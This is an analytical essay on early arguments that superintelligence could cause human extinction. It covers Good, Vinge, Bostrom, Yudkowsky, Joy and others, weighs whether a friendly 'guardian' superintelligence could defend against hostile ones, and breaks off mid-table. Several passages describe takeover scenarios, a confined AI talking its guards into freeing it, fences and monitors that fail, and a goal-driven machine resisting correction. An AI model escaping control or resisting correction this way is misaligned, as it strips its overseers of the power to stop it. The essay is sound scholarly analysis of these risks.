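# Superintelligence as an Extinction Risk and the Proposal to Defend Against It with a Friendly Superintelligence

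## The danger of superhuman intelligence and the proposed defence

A superintelligence is a mind, made of any material, that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Around 2000, a small group of computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers argued that people might create one within a few decades and that it could cause human extinction. Some of them proposed building a benevolent superintelligence before anyone built a hostile one, and relying on it for protection.

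The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such a mind must excel. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was strong at only one game. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, and both are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect.

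### Routes to a superhuman mind

These writers also considered routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), listed four routes. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counts as a single superhuman mind. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly, including through genetic enhancement. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit co-founded in 2000 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a similar list on its website: brain enhancement, direct links between brains and computers, or AI. The blogger Nicolas Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, preserved the passage.

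Uploading is another possible route to superintelligence. An upload is a human mind copied, with its memory and personality, from a brain into a computer that reproduces the brain's workings. A new upload would be no more intelligent than the original person, but its owner could copy it cheaply, speed it up or alter it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called an upload that somebody has enhanced to the point of superintelligence a "transcending upload".

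Vinge called the result of speed alone weak superhumanity, and he doubted that it was the important kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast, might live through a thousand years of experience without gaining any human insight. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in the quality of thought, though he admitted that it was hard to say what that would be like.

Vinge thought that improving people was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped that it would be safer, but by the end of the essay he had largely given up that hope. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". People have evolved as rivals over millions of years, and Vinge conceded that a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than one built on "fang and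 talon".

### The intelligence explosion

The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which a mind improves its own ability to improve itself. The phrase comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes in the Second World War. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small further increase in cost would give it that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good wrote that science would develop explosively at that stage.

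*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

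The argument makes it plausible that each machine can be followed by a better one, but it leaves open how much better and how soon. If each generation improved half as much as the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first step. Vinge described one way the process could stall: engineers fail to automate the growing complexity of hardware design, performance levels off, and people end up with very powerful computers on which nothing ever "wakes up". He still expected runaway improvement. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would create a comparable gap between themselves and us. He called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the future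 stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Bostrom also gave reasons to expect a sudden final stage. He thought reaching human-level AI was much harder than going on from there. A machine at that level could improve its own source code and design better hardware, and anyone with spare computers could copy it at almost no cost. He thought the final stage might then take days rather than years, but he gave no probability for this.

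Good later reversed his view of where this would lead. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper usually leave this sentence out. They also tend to drop Good's proviso that the machine will be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat found a biographical note that Good had written in the third person for an award in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He offered no new technical argument, but he had lost confidence that rival countries would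 hold back.

### Why superintelligence looked like a separate kind of danger

Unlike a virus or a bomb, a superintelligence could study the defences against it. To show why confinement might fail, Vinge imagined a person locked in a house, with a narrow data line to guards who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the guards is nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Bostrom agreed that a machine with only a text channel might talk its handlers into releasing it, and he cited Yudkowsky's "AI Box" experiment as preliminary evidence. That evidence is thin because a human played the part of the machine, so it shows at most that people can be persuaded.

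Vinge was no more hopeful about rules or laws. He thought a machine with built-in rules strict enough to make it safe would be less capable than one without them, and competitors would build the more capable version. Bans would fail for the same reason. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so if one country forbids it, another will develop it first. This claim is about politics rather than minds, and Vinge asserted it more than he defended it. If it is false, restraint is an alternative to building a defensive machine.

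The second worry was that a mistake might be final. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People usually manage hazards by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, which is how engineers made cars and reactors safer after accidents. This approach fails if nobody survives the first accident, so Bostrom held that people must foresee existential risks and pay for prevention before the first case. Superintelligence fits this description if the first one could block any later correction, which is a further assumption.

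Writers in the early 2000s thought that a superintelligence could be dangerous without the resentment or lust for power that makes machines rebel in films. They saw those drives as products of human evolution that an artificial mind need not share. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, discussed an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. The AI converts the whole solar system into computing machinery to do so, and everybody dies. Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

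Such stories show what a wrong goal could lead to, given enough power, but not how often engineers would produce one. Yudkowsky had a sceptic raise the Riemann example, and replied that it frightens us because every listener can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly. A machine that fully understood how people make that judgement might avoid the error. The narrower claim, that intelligence does not by itself produce kindness, was less disputed. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) to say which parts of the case he denied, Caplan agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice".

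### The best defence against unfriendly AI

Yudkowsky proposed a solution he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and whose actions benefit humans and do them no harm. He rejected any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the AI improved. The AI's own goals had to be benevolent and stay that way through every round of self-improvement. Researchers now usually call this aligned AI. Unfriendly AI, or misaligned AI, has goals that conflict with human survival or welfare, whether through error or by intent.

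Bostrom gave a reason to think that a friendly superintelligence could stay friendly. A mind judges each possible action by the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is human welfare, it has no reason to give itself a different goal, because doing so would make human welfare less likely. Bostrom limited the argument to minds with one clearly defined top goal, which humans seem to lack. The argument also covers only deliberate change, so a machine could still damage its own goals by mistake.

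The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes protection against existential risks, has a slogan for the defensive use of such a machine: "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI." The slogan heads *AIShield*, a page by Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other members of the foundation's scientific advisory board. The present text probably dates from the mid-2010s or later, although the slogan sounds like one from the early 2000s. The text mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was still called the Singularity Institute in 2012. It also mentions Elon Musk's worries about AI, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2015) cited when it launched a chatbot meant to interest the public in Friendly AI.

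Bach and colleagues describe three ways in which a general AI, one able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, might do harm. Its owner might build it for malevolent ends. It might have human-like emotions and turn on people as humans sometimes do, though Bach and colleagues consider this unlikely except in human-machine hybrids and simulations of the human brain. Or it might pursue a decent goal in a terrible way, such as by eradicating all mammals when ordered to eradicate malaria. Even an AI that avoided such mistakes might serve its maker's values too faithfully. For example, if Plato had controlled a superintelligence, he would have had it build the perfect Platonic society and preserve it for ever.

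The page also undercuts its own slogan. It predicts that the first general AI will probably not be friendly, because most AI developers are not trying to make friendly systems and because self-awareness might arise by accident. If the first superintelligence can prevent all later ones, a Friendly AI that comes second is no defence. As a fallback, the page proposes granting AIs equal rights, in the hope that they will do the same for humans. That relies on a sense of reciprocity, the sort of human trait that the page elsewhere tells readers not to expect in a machine.

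### Two claims and four conditions

The slogan can mean that people should make whatever AI they build friendly. This is prevention, and hardly anyone would object to it. The slogan can also mean that a friendly superintelligence would protect people from hostile ones that others have built. A guardian is a friendly superintelligence that has been given, or has taken on, the job of preventing harm from other superintelligences. Bach and colleagues never explain how a guardian would do this. The benefits they list are progress against disease, hunger and energy shortages.

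Someone can accept that a friendly superintelligence would reduce the other dangers humanity faces and still doubt that it could defend against a hostile superintelligence. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would reduce the danger of war and terrorism with advanced nanotechnology, and concluded that people should develop it, with great care, as soon as possible. One can extend the same reasoning to pandemics. In these cases, the superintelligence is much more capable than its opponent, which is either a disease or a group of humans with a dangerous tool. It may have no such advantage over a hostile superintelligence, which may be equally intelligent or have started earlier, and may only need to destroy while the friendly one must protect everyone.

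For a guardian to serve as a defence against hostile superintelligence, four conditions must hold together:

1. **It must be truly benevolent.** Its goals must favour human survival and welfare, and must go on doing so as it improves itself. A guardian that fails here is itself an unfriendly superintelligence, and one that people have chosen to trust.
2. **It must arrive in time.** It has to be working before a hostile superintelligence can do irreversible harm or prevent the guardian's construction.
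3. **It must be able to stop hostile rivals.** This depends on its lead over them and on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to protect against an attack compared with carrying it out.
4. **It must hold its power in a way that people could accept.** Protection at the price of permanent subjection would itself be a drastic loss of humanity's potential.

If any one of the four fails, the guardian fails as a defence, and each of the later proposals, objections and experiments bears on at least one of them. The four also conflict with each other. While a careful project makes sure of its machine's goals, a less careful one can overtake it. Making the guardian stronger against its rivals also makes it harder for anyone else to stop or correct.

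At the limit, the defending superintelligence becomes a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be one. Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, since it could end arms races that independent powers cannot stop. It need not be oppressive, and could leave daily life alone while enforcing a few background rules almost unnoticed. But if a singleton went wrong, people could not emigrate, and there would be no neighbours to outcompete it, intervene or set a better example, as there are when a single state goes wrong today.

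## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and his case against shields

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to general readers in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could each cause human extinction. He considered building defences against these technologies, decided they would be at least as dangerous, and proposed that people give up some of the research instead.

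### How robots might displace people

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle, who was sitting with Joy, objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had regarded ideas like Kurzweil's as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record, and he left with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

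Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski imagined machines that do everything better than humans. People might hand over more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite might keep control and no longer need anyone else's labour. It could then kill everyone else, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or keep them like domestic animals. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in this reasoning.

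Joy took an economic version of the danger from the roboticist Hans Moravec. When the Panama isthmus joined the Americas, northern placental mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and drive prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. He added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. Robots would therefore displace people in this way only if people lost control of government, as in Kaczynski's first outcome.

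Both stories could happen without a hostile machine or an attack, so a guardian that watched only for attacks would miss them. To prevent them, a guardian would need power over prices, property and government, which makes it harder to meet the fourth condition, that people could accept its power.

Joy also worried about people who turned themselves into machines. Moravec had described how dangerous a human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot", and Joy doubted that anyone who moved into a robot body would still be human. His friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis addressed how the change would feel but left open whether humans would survive it.

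### Self-replication and the odds of extinction

Joy grouped robots with microbes and nanomachines because all of them might copy themselves, so one could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists call this the grey goo problem. Joy thought that once the first intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

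Joy saw two further differences from nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. The new technologies would require no rare materials or large facilities, so individuals or small groups could do enormous harm with knowledge alone. Governments had also developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas competing companies were developing the new technologies for profit.

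Joy gave no estimate of the danger himself but quoted two other people. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Both figures cover extinction from any cause, not from superintelligence specifically. Joy also recalled that physicists had gone ahead with the first atomic test after calculating a three-in-a-million chance that it would destroy the world.

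### Why a shield might be as dangerous as the threat

Joy's first example of a shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet nuclear missiles. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let only a few per cent of missiles through, but that a shield over a whole country was nonsense. Clarke suspected that total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would also produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles.

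Drexler had proposed a shield against grey goo that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, using nanomachines to find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. He extended the objection to shields against robotics and genetic engineering. He argued that nobody could build adequate shields in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were supposed to stop.

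Joy's claim about the danger of shields is a strong one, as a calculation shows. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a shield, *h* the chance that the shield itself causes one, and *e* the share of other catastrophes that a working shield prevents. The total risk with the shield is then *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *e*)*p*. Suppose that *p* is 30 per cent, Leslie's figure, and *h* is 10 per cent. A shield that prevents all other catastrophes cuts the total risk to 10 per cent, and one that prevents half of them cuts it to 23.5 per cent. Both shields are dangerous but still worth having if the only alternative is to do nothing. Joy's claim amounts to saying that *h* is at least as large as *p*, in which case no shield is worth building. He supported the claim with little more than the comparison to autoimmune disease.

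For a guardian superintelligence, though, a high *h* is plausible. A guardian that fails the first condition, benevolence, is itself the disaster people feared, whereas a failed missile interceptor leaves the defenders no worse off than before. Much of the knowledge needed to build a guardian would also help someone build a hostile superintelligence. Joy's doubt that shields could be ready in time bears on the second condition.

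The comparison with an immune system fails in one respect, because immune cells attack the body when they mistake it for an invader, while a truly friendly superintelligence would understand what it was protecting and want to protect it. Kurzweil defended most other kinds of shield, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote that no purely technical strategy would work against dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, replied that this is untrue if the strategy is to design the greater intelligence itself. Kurzweil's point is a good argument against relying on fences and monitors that people put around a finished machine. Under Hibbard's strategy, safety depends almost entirely on whether the guardian's goals are benevolent.

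### Relinquishment

Joy's own remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This is broader than most current calls to ban superintelligence, which would allow other AI research to continue.

Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them because they were hard to create but easy for others to copy, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned that policy into a treaty. Joy wanted a similar system of verification on a much larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He admitted that people would lose privacy and companies would lose some of their secrets. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the one doctors take, and to report colleagues who broke it.

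The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The Register (2000), a technology news site, was sceptical of the proposed verification system within days of the essay's appearance. Joy himself pointed out that inspectors would have a harder job than in 1945, because nuclear tests release measurable radioactivity, whereas the military and commercial uses of the new technologies are hard to separate. He also described the Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal to put nuclear work under international control that the United Nations never adopted.

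### Replies: bans leak, so speed up the defences

Many of Joy's critics agreed that the technologies were dangerous but rejected his proposal to give them up. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, objected that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, thought that even near-universal agreement would be useless. He said in an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. That makes the ban useless only if so few people can develop the technology without everyone else's money, equipment and published results; if they can't, the ban would still delay them.

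Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called the developments inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight. In a version for Communications of the ACM, he argued that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. He also thought it impossible to stop nanotechnology alone, since it is the end point of a trend towards smaller parts across all of engineering. A broad ban, he said, would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases.

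Kurzweil did support giving up some narrowly defined technologies. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, that nanotechnologists should not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. He also liked Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a nanomachine carries no instructions for copying itself and has to get them from a secure central server. For everything else he relied on defences, regulation and computer-assisted surveillance.

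Kurzweil's evidence that defences can keep up was the computer virus. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but protective software had kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefit of computers. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that this makes people more willing to release them and less serious about stopping them, so the response to a lethal replicator would be much stronger. This is a fair point about effort, but antivirus companies learn from attacks that have already happened, an approach Bostrom had ruled out for existential risks, and the virus writers they face are no cleverer than their own programmers.

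The Lifeboat Foundation's general policy is to do everything possible to speed up defensive technologies. Its *FAQ* explains that slowing dangerous ones is usually not feasible. The foundation's NanoShield is a more elaborate form of Drexler's immune system. The foundation concedes that the shield's owners could use it to oppress people, and that a software bug or a hacker could make it destructive. It thus accepts much of Joy's objection but wants to build the shield anyway. Against robotics, it endorses the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI proposal without a similar warning.

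Joy's position soon moved some way towards his critics'. The foundation lists him, with Kurzweil, as a backer of its BioShield, a proposed $100 billion programme to develop technologies against viruses. According to the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*, by December 2003 he was telling Wired that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start". Bostrom had already used a similar idea to argue for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. Joy could support vaccines without contradicting himself, because a vaccine does not choose its targets or resist withdrawal. His objection is strongest against defences that act on their own, and a guardian superintelligence would have more freedom to act than any other proposed defence.

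### Three other books for general readers

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Superintelligent machines are a small part of the book. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, named them as one of three technological threats, alongside genetically modified organisms and self-reproducing nanomachines. In *Apocalypse Now*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling summarized the dangers as nuclear, biological and environmental, and did not include machines.

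Rees gave our present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century, counting all the threats together. QBD's *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, a bookseller's description, applies those odds to "our species", which is a much more frightening claim because a civilisation can end without the species dying out. In a summary of his view for Times Higher Education, Rees again wrote that technology might threaten "our civilisation". He thought that an international moratorium could slow some lines of research but not stop them, and he saw self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. AI later became more prominent in his warnings. In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015), he wrote of a post-human future, though he also called scientists "rotten forecasters".

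Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, wrote even less about machines in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The passages on robots that Stone (2005) discusses in *Anti-Prognostication* come from pages 41 and 42 of the 322-page book. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reports that Posner quickly set superintelligent machines aside as decades away. His four main risks were asteroids, accidents in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. In *Catastrophe* (2005), the investor and blogger Peter was disappointed and guessed that Posner saw AI as an engineering problem to which a lawyer and economist could contribute little.

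MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* collects Posner's main passages on the subject, including his suggestion that humans may turn out to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". He held that a robot need not be conscious to be destructive, which answers Searle's objection in the hotel bar. He seems to have known Kurzweil's book but not Joy's essay or the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Unlike them, he worried that robots would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". In *Catastrophe*, Posner (2004) also wrote that enhancing people into "near-gods" might itself count as a form of extinction.

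Posner put no probability on any of this, but for accelerators he assumed, for the sake of argument, a one-in-ten-million annual chance of destroying the Earth. He valued the human race at 600 trillion dollars, which gives an expected loss of 60 million dollars a year. By the same method, a one-in-a-million annual risk from robots would give an expected loss of 600 million dollars a year, so even a tiny probability would have justified more than two pages on the subject.

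Posner's remedies were mostly institutional, and included scientific training for lawyers, a court staffed by judges with a scientific education, and a centre for assessing catastrophic risks. He also suggested that slowing technology down might be the right response to the dangers it creates. The legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, describes another of his proposals, a federal board with the power to forbid research that poses an "undue risk" to human survival. Such a board would enforce relinquishment in only one country. Rosen thought that few of Posner's proposals had a realistic chance of adoption.

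Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who had tried to build artificial brains, wrote *The Artilect War* (2005) about superintelligent machines. He called them artilects, short for artificial intellects, and expected them to become trillions of trillions of times more capable than humans. The war is between "Cosmists," people who want to build artilects and regard doing so as humanity's destiny, and "Terrans," people who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk everyone's extermination. De Garis expected the Terrans to strike first, before the machines became too strong, in a war late in this century that would kill billions. He extrapolated that figure from the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

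Hugo de Garis gave no numerical probability that artilects, his term for superintelligent machines, would exterminate humans, but he insisted that nobody could reduce the risk to zero. The only remedy he offered was an early public debate, and he sided uneasily with the Cosmists, who want to build artilects, against the Terrans, who oppose it. His scenario reveals a problem that Joy had missed. To a Terran, a team building a guardian looks the same as a team building any other superintelligence, and outsiders cannot check its promise of benevolence. The attempt to build a defence could therefore start a war before any machine was dangerous.

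### Joy's predictions in 2026

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied technology and society, answered Joy by recalling that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true, and Joy's forecasts for nanotechnology have also failed. He expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, to become enormously lucrative by 2010, but chipmakers still pattern silicon with light. He also thought a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but none had come by 2020.

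Joy's forecast about computing power was more accurate. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. The fastest AI chips are already close to that ratio on the simple arithmetic they are designed for, although they cost far more than a personal computer. Engineers achieved this by improving silicon, without the molecular circuits on which Joy had based his forecast.

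Joy's date for an intelligent robot, also 2030, has not yet arrived. Today's best AI systems outdo most specialists at parts of mathematics and programming, but no robot can build copies of itself unaided. The extinction odds he quoted still can't be tested, since 26 years of survival are compatible with both estimates.

Joy was right that companies would lead the work and that competition would make it hard to stop. He also expected knowledge alone to be enough, but so far developing the most capable AI has also taken vast numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can find and count. Relinquishment would therefore be easier to verify for AI than he feared, at least while the leading systems need so much hardware. However, a finished AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

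## Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of extinction risks and the argument for superintelligence first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, even though he ranked badly programmed superintelligence among the most likely causes of human extinction. Bill Joy, whom Bostrom thanked for discussions, had asked which technologies people should give up. Bostrom thought most of them would arrive whatever anyone decided, so he asked what order they should come in.

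### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local but terminal for its victims, and an existential risk is both global and terminal. By this standard, even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

He then divided existential risks into four classes. Three of them depend on the idea of posthumanity, a society of beings that technology has made far more capable and longer-lived than humans today.

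| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or malice | Nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never reach posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable | Flawed superintelligence, a repressive world regime |
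| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses almost everything people value | Evolution that favours efficiency over everything else |

Bostrom listed eleven "bangs", or sudden disasters, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, followed by engineered pathogens, nanotechnology accidents, something unforeseen, physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids or comets, and runaway global warming. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no probability for any single entry, so the ranking doesn't show how large he thought the risk from superintelligence was.

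In Bostrom's scenario, the superintelligence goes wrong because its programmers mistake a subgoal for a supergoal. A mind pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means to something else. People want the answer to a mathematical problem because it will be useful to them. If the programmers make the answer itself the supergoal, the machine has no reason to spare anyone while solving the problem. Bostrom used Yudkowsky's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question.

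Bostrom was concerned about a single mind with an enormous advantage over everyone else. In a footnote, he considered it extremely unlikely that humans would die in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, although the idea was common in the media. Few films end with everyone dying suddenly, and he suspected that people overrate dangers that make good stories.

Superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, where a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals without necessarily ending all intelligent life. An enhanced upload might take over in a similar way. Bostrom's repressive world regime could also depend on a superintelligence, if a small group controlled the first one and chose its goals. A guardian could therefore fail the condition of benevolence even if it did exactly what its programmers intended, because it could be serving the wrong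 people.

Superintelligence appears in more than one class, so its place among the bangs understates its share of the total risk. Bostrom thought shrieks had a substantial probability and crunches were much less likely than bangs. He wrote that putting the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

That figure covers all four classes and has no deadline, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone or a forecast about machines. Bostrom called it a subjective opinion, not a sum of the risks on his list, and based it partly on indirect arguments such as the absence of any visible alien civilisation. That absence could mean that intelligent life often arises and then destroys itself, or that life hardly ever gets as far as we have, and Bostrom conceded that we can infer little from it about our own prospects.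 He added that even a one per cent risk would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake.

### Differential technological development

Like many of Joy's critics, Bostrom doubted that bans would hold. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-damaging chemicals, since a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on replicators that can consume the biosphere could cause human extinction. He therefore focused on how fast each technology develops and which comes first, which he thought would be easier to influence than whether a technology arrives.

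Bostrom called this policy differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, governments would pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay the development of biological weapons for as long as possible. If a technology helped attackers and defenders equally, Bostrom regarded it as neutral unless it came from countries "we identify as responsible". He did not explain who "we" were, and a rival country would presumably consider different countries responsible.

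If a laboratory built the first molecular assembler when dangerous replicators were much easier to design than defences against them, Bostrom also wanted a coalition of states to restrict the use of assemblers until the defences were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the coalition should use or threaten force, even if that country had attacked nobody.

Bostrom had just listed superintelligence as a danger, but he also put it among the technologies to speed up, along with surveillance and human intelligence enhancement, because each could reduce a wide range of other risks. Superintelligence therefore fits awkwardly into a scheme that separates dangerous technologies from beneficial ones.

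### Why superintelligence should come before nanotechnology

The clearest version of the argument is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Bostrom published the following year. Together with the 2002 paper, it gives four steps:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks whatever they build first.
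2. A superintelligence that turns out well would greatly reduce the risks from nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology that turns out well would do little to reduce the risks from superintelligence.
4. People therefore face the lowest total risk if superintelligence comes first.

The second step depends on weapons arriving before adequate defences. Bostrom expected destructive replicators to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide system to stop them, so there would be a dangerous interval between the two. A superintelligence would shorten this interval by speeding up nanotechnology as a whole. If research went ten times faster, an interval of ten years would shrink to one. This helps much less if the attackers have a superintelligence of their own.

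The third step is easier to accept, because a shield against microscopic robots would not correct a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thinks it important to reach superintelligence through uploads has a reason to want nanotechnology first.

Yudkowsky had made a parallel argument in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He also believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but said this was beside the point. He added that AI was the only one of these technologies that people could give a conscience. A Friendly AI working in nanotechnology would help enthusiastically with protective systems and refuse to develop weapons. His agreement with Bostrom is weak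 evidence that they were right, because they were reading each other's drafts. Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's ranking of superintelligence as fourth out of eleven, and Bostrom cited an early version of Yudkowsky's text.

Yudkowsky also warned against avoiding one risk by taking on a larger one. People who treat every existential risk as equally unacceptable may reject a plan with a definite 20 per cent risk. They may prefer a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk, even though its total risk is 85.5 per cent.

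Yudkowsky also had a reason for haste unrelated to nanotechnology. As computers become more powerful, people need less skill to build an AI, because they can replace understanding with brute force. But making the AI friendly takes as much understanding as before. The longer the world waits, the more people can build a dangerous AI without knowing how to build a safe one. With enough computing power, someone might even create an AI by accident. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after computers became powerful enough for AI. He assumed that researchers would not learn how to make AI friendly fast enough to keep up with the hardware.

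### A worked example

Neither writer put numbers into the argument, so the ones here are invented. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential disaster if people face it unaided, and a 2 per cent chance if a superintelligence helps them. Suppose superintelligence itself has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

| Course | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
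| Nanotechnology first | 0.80 × 0.70 | 56% |
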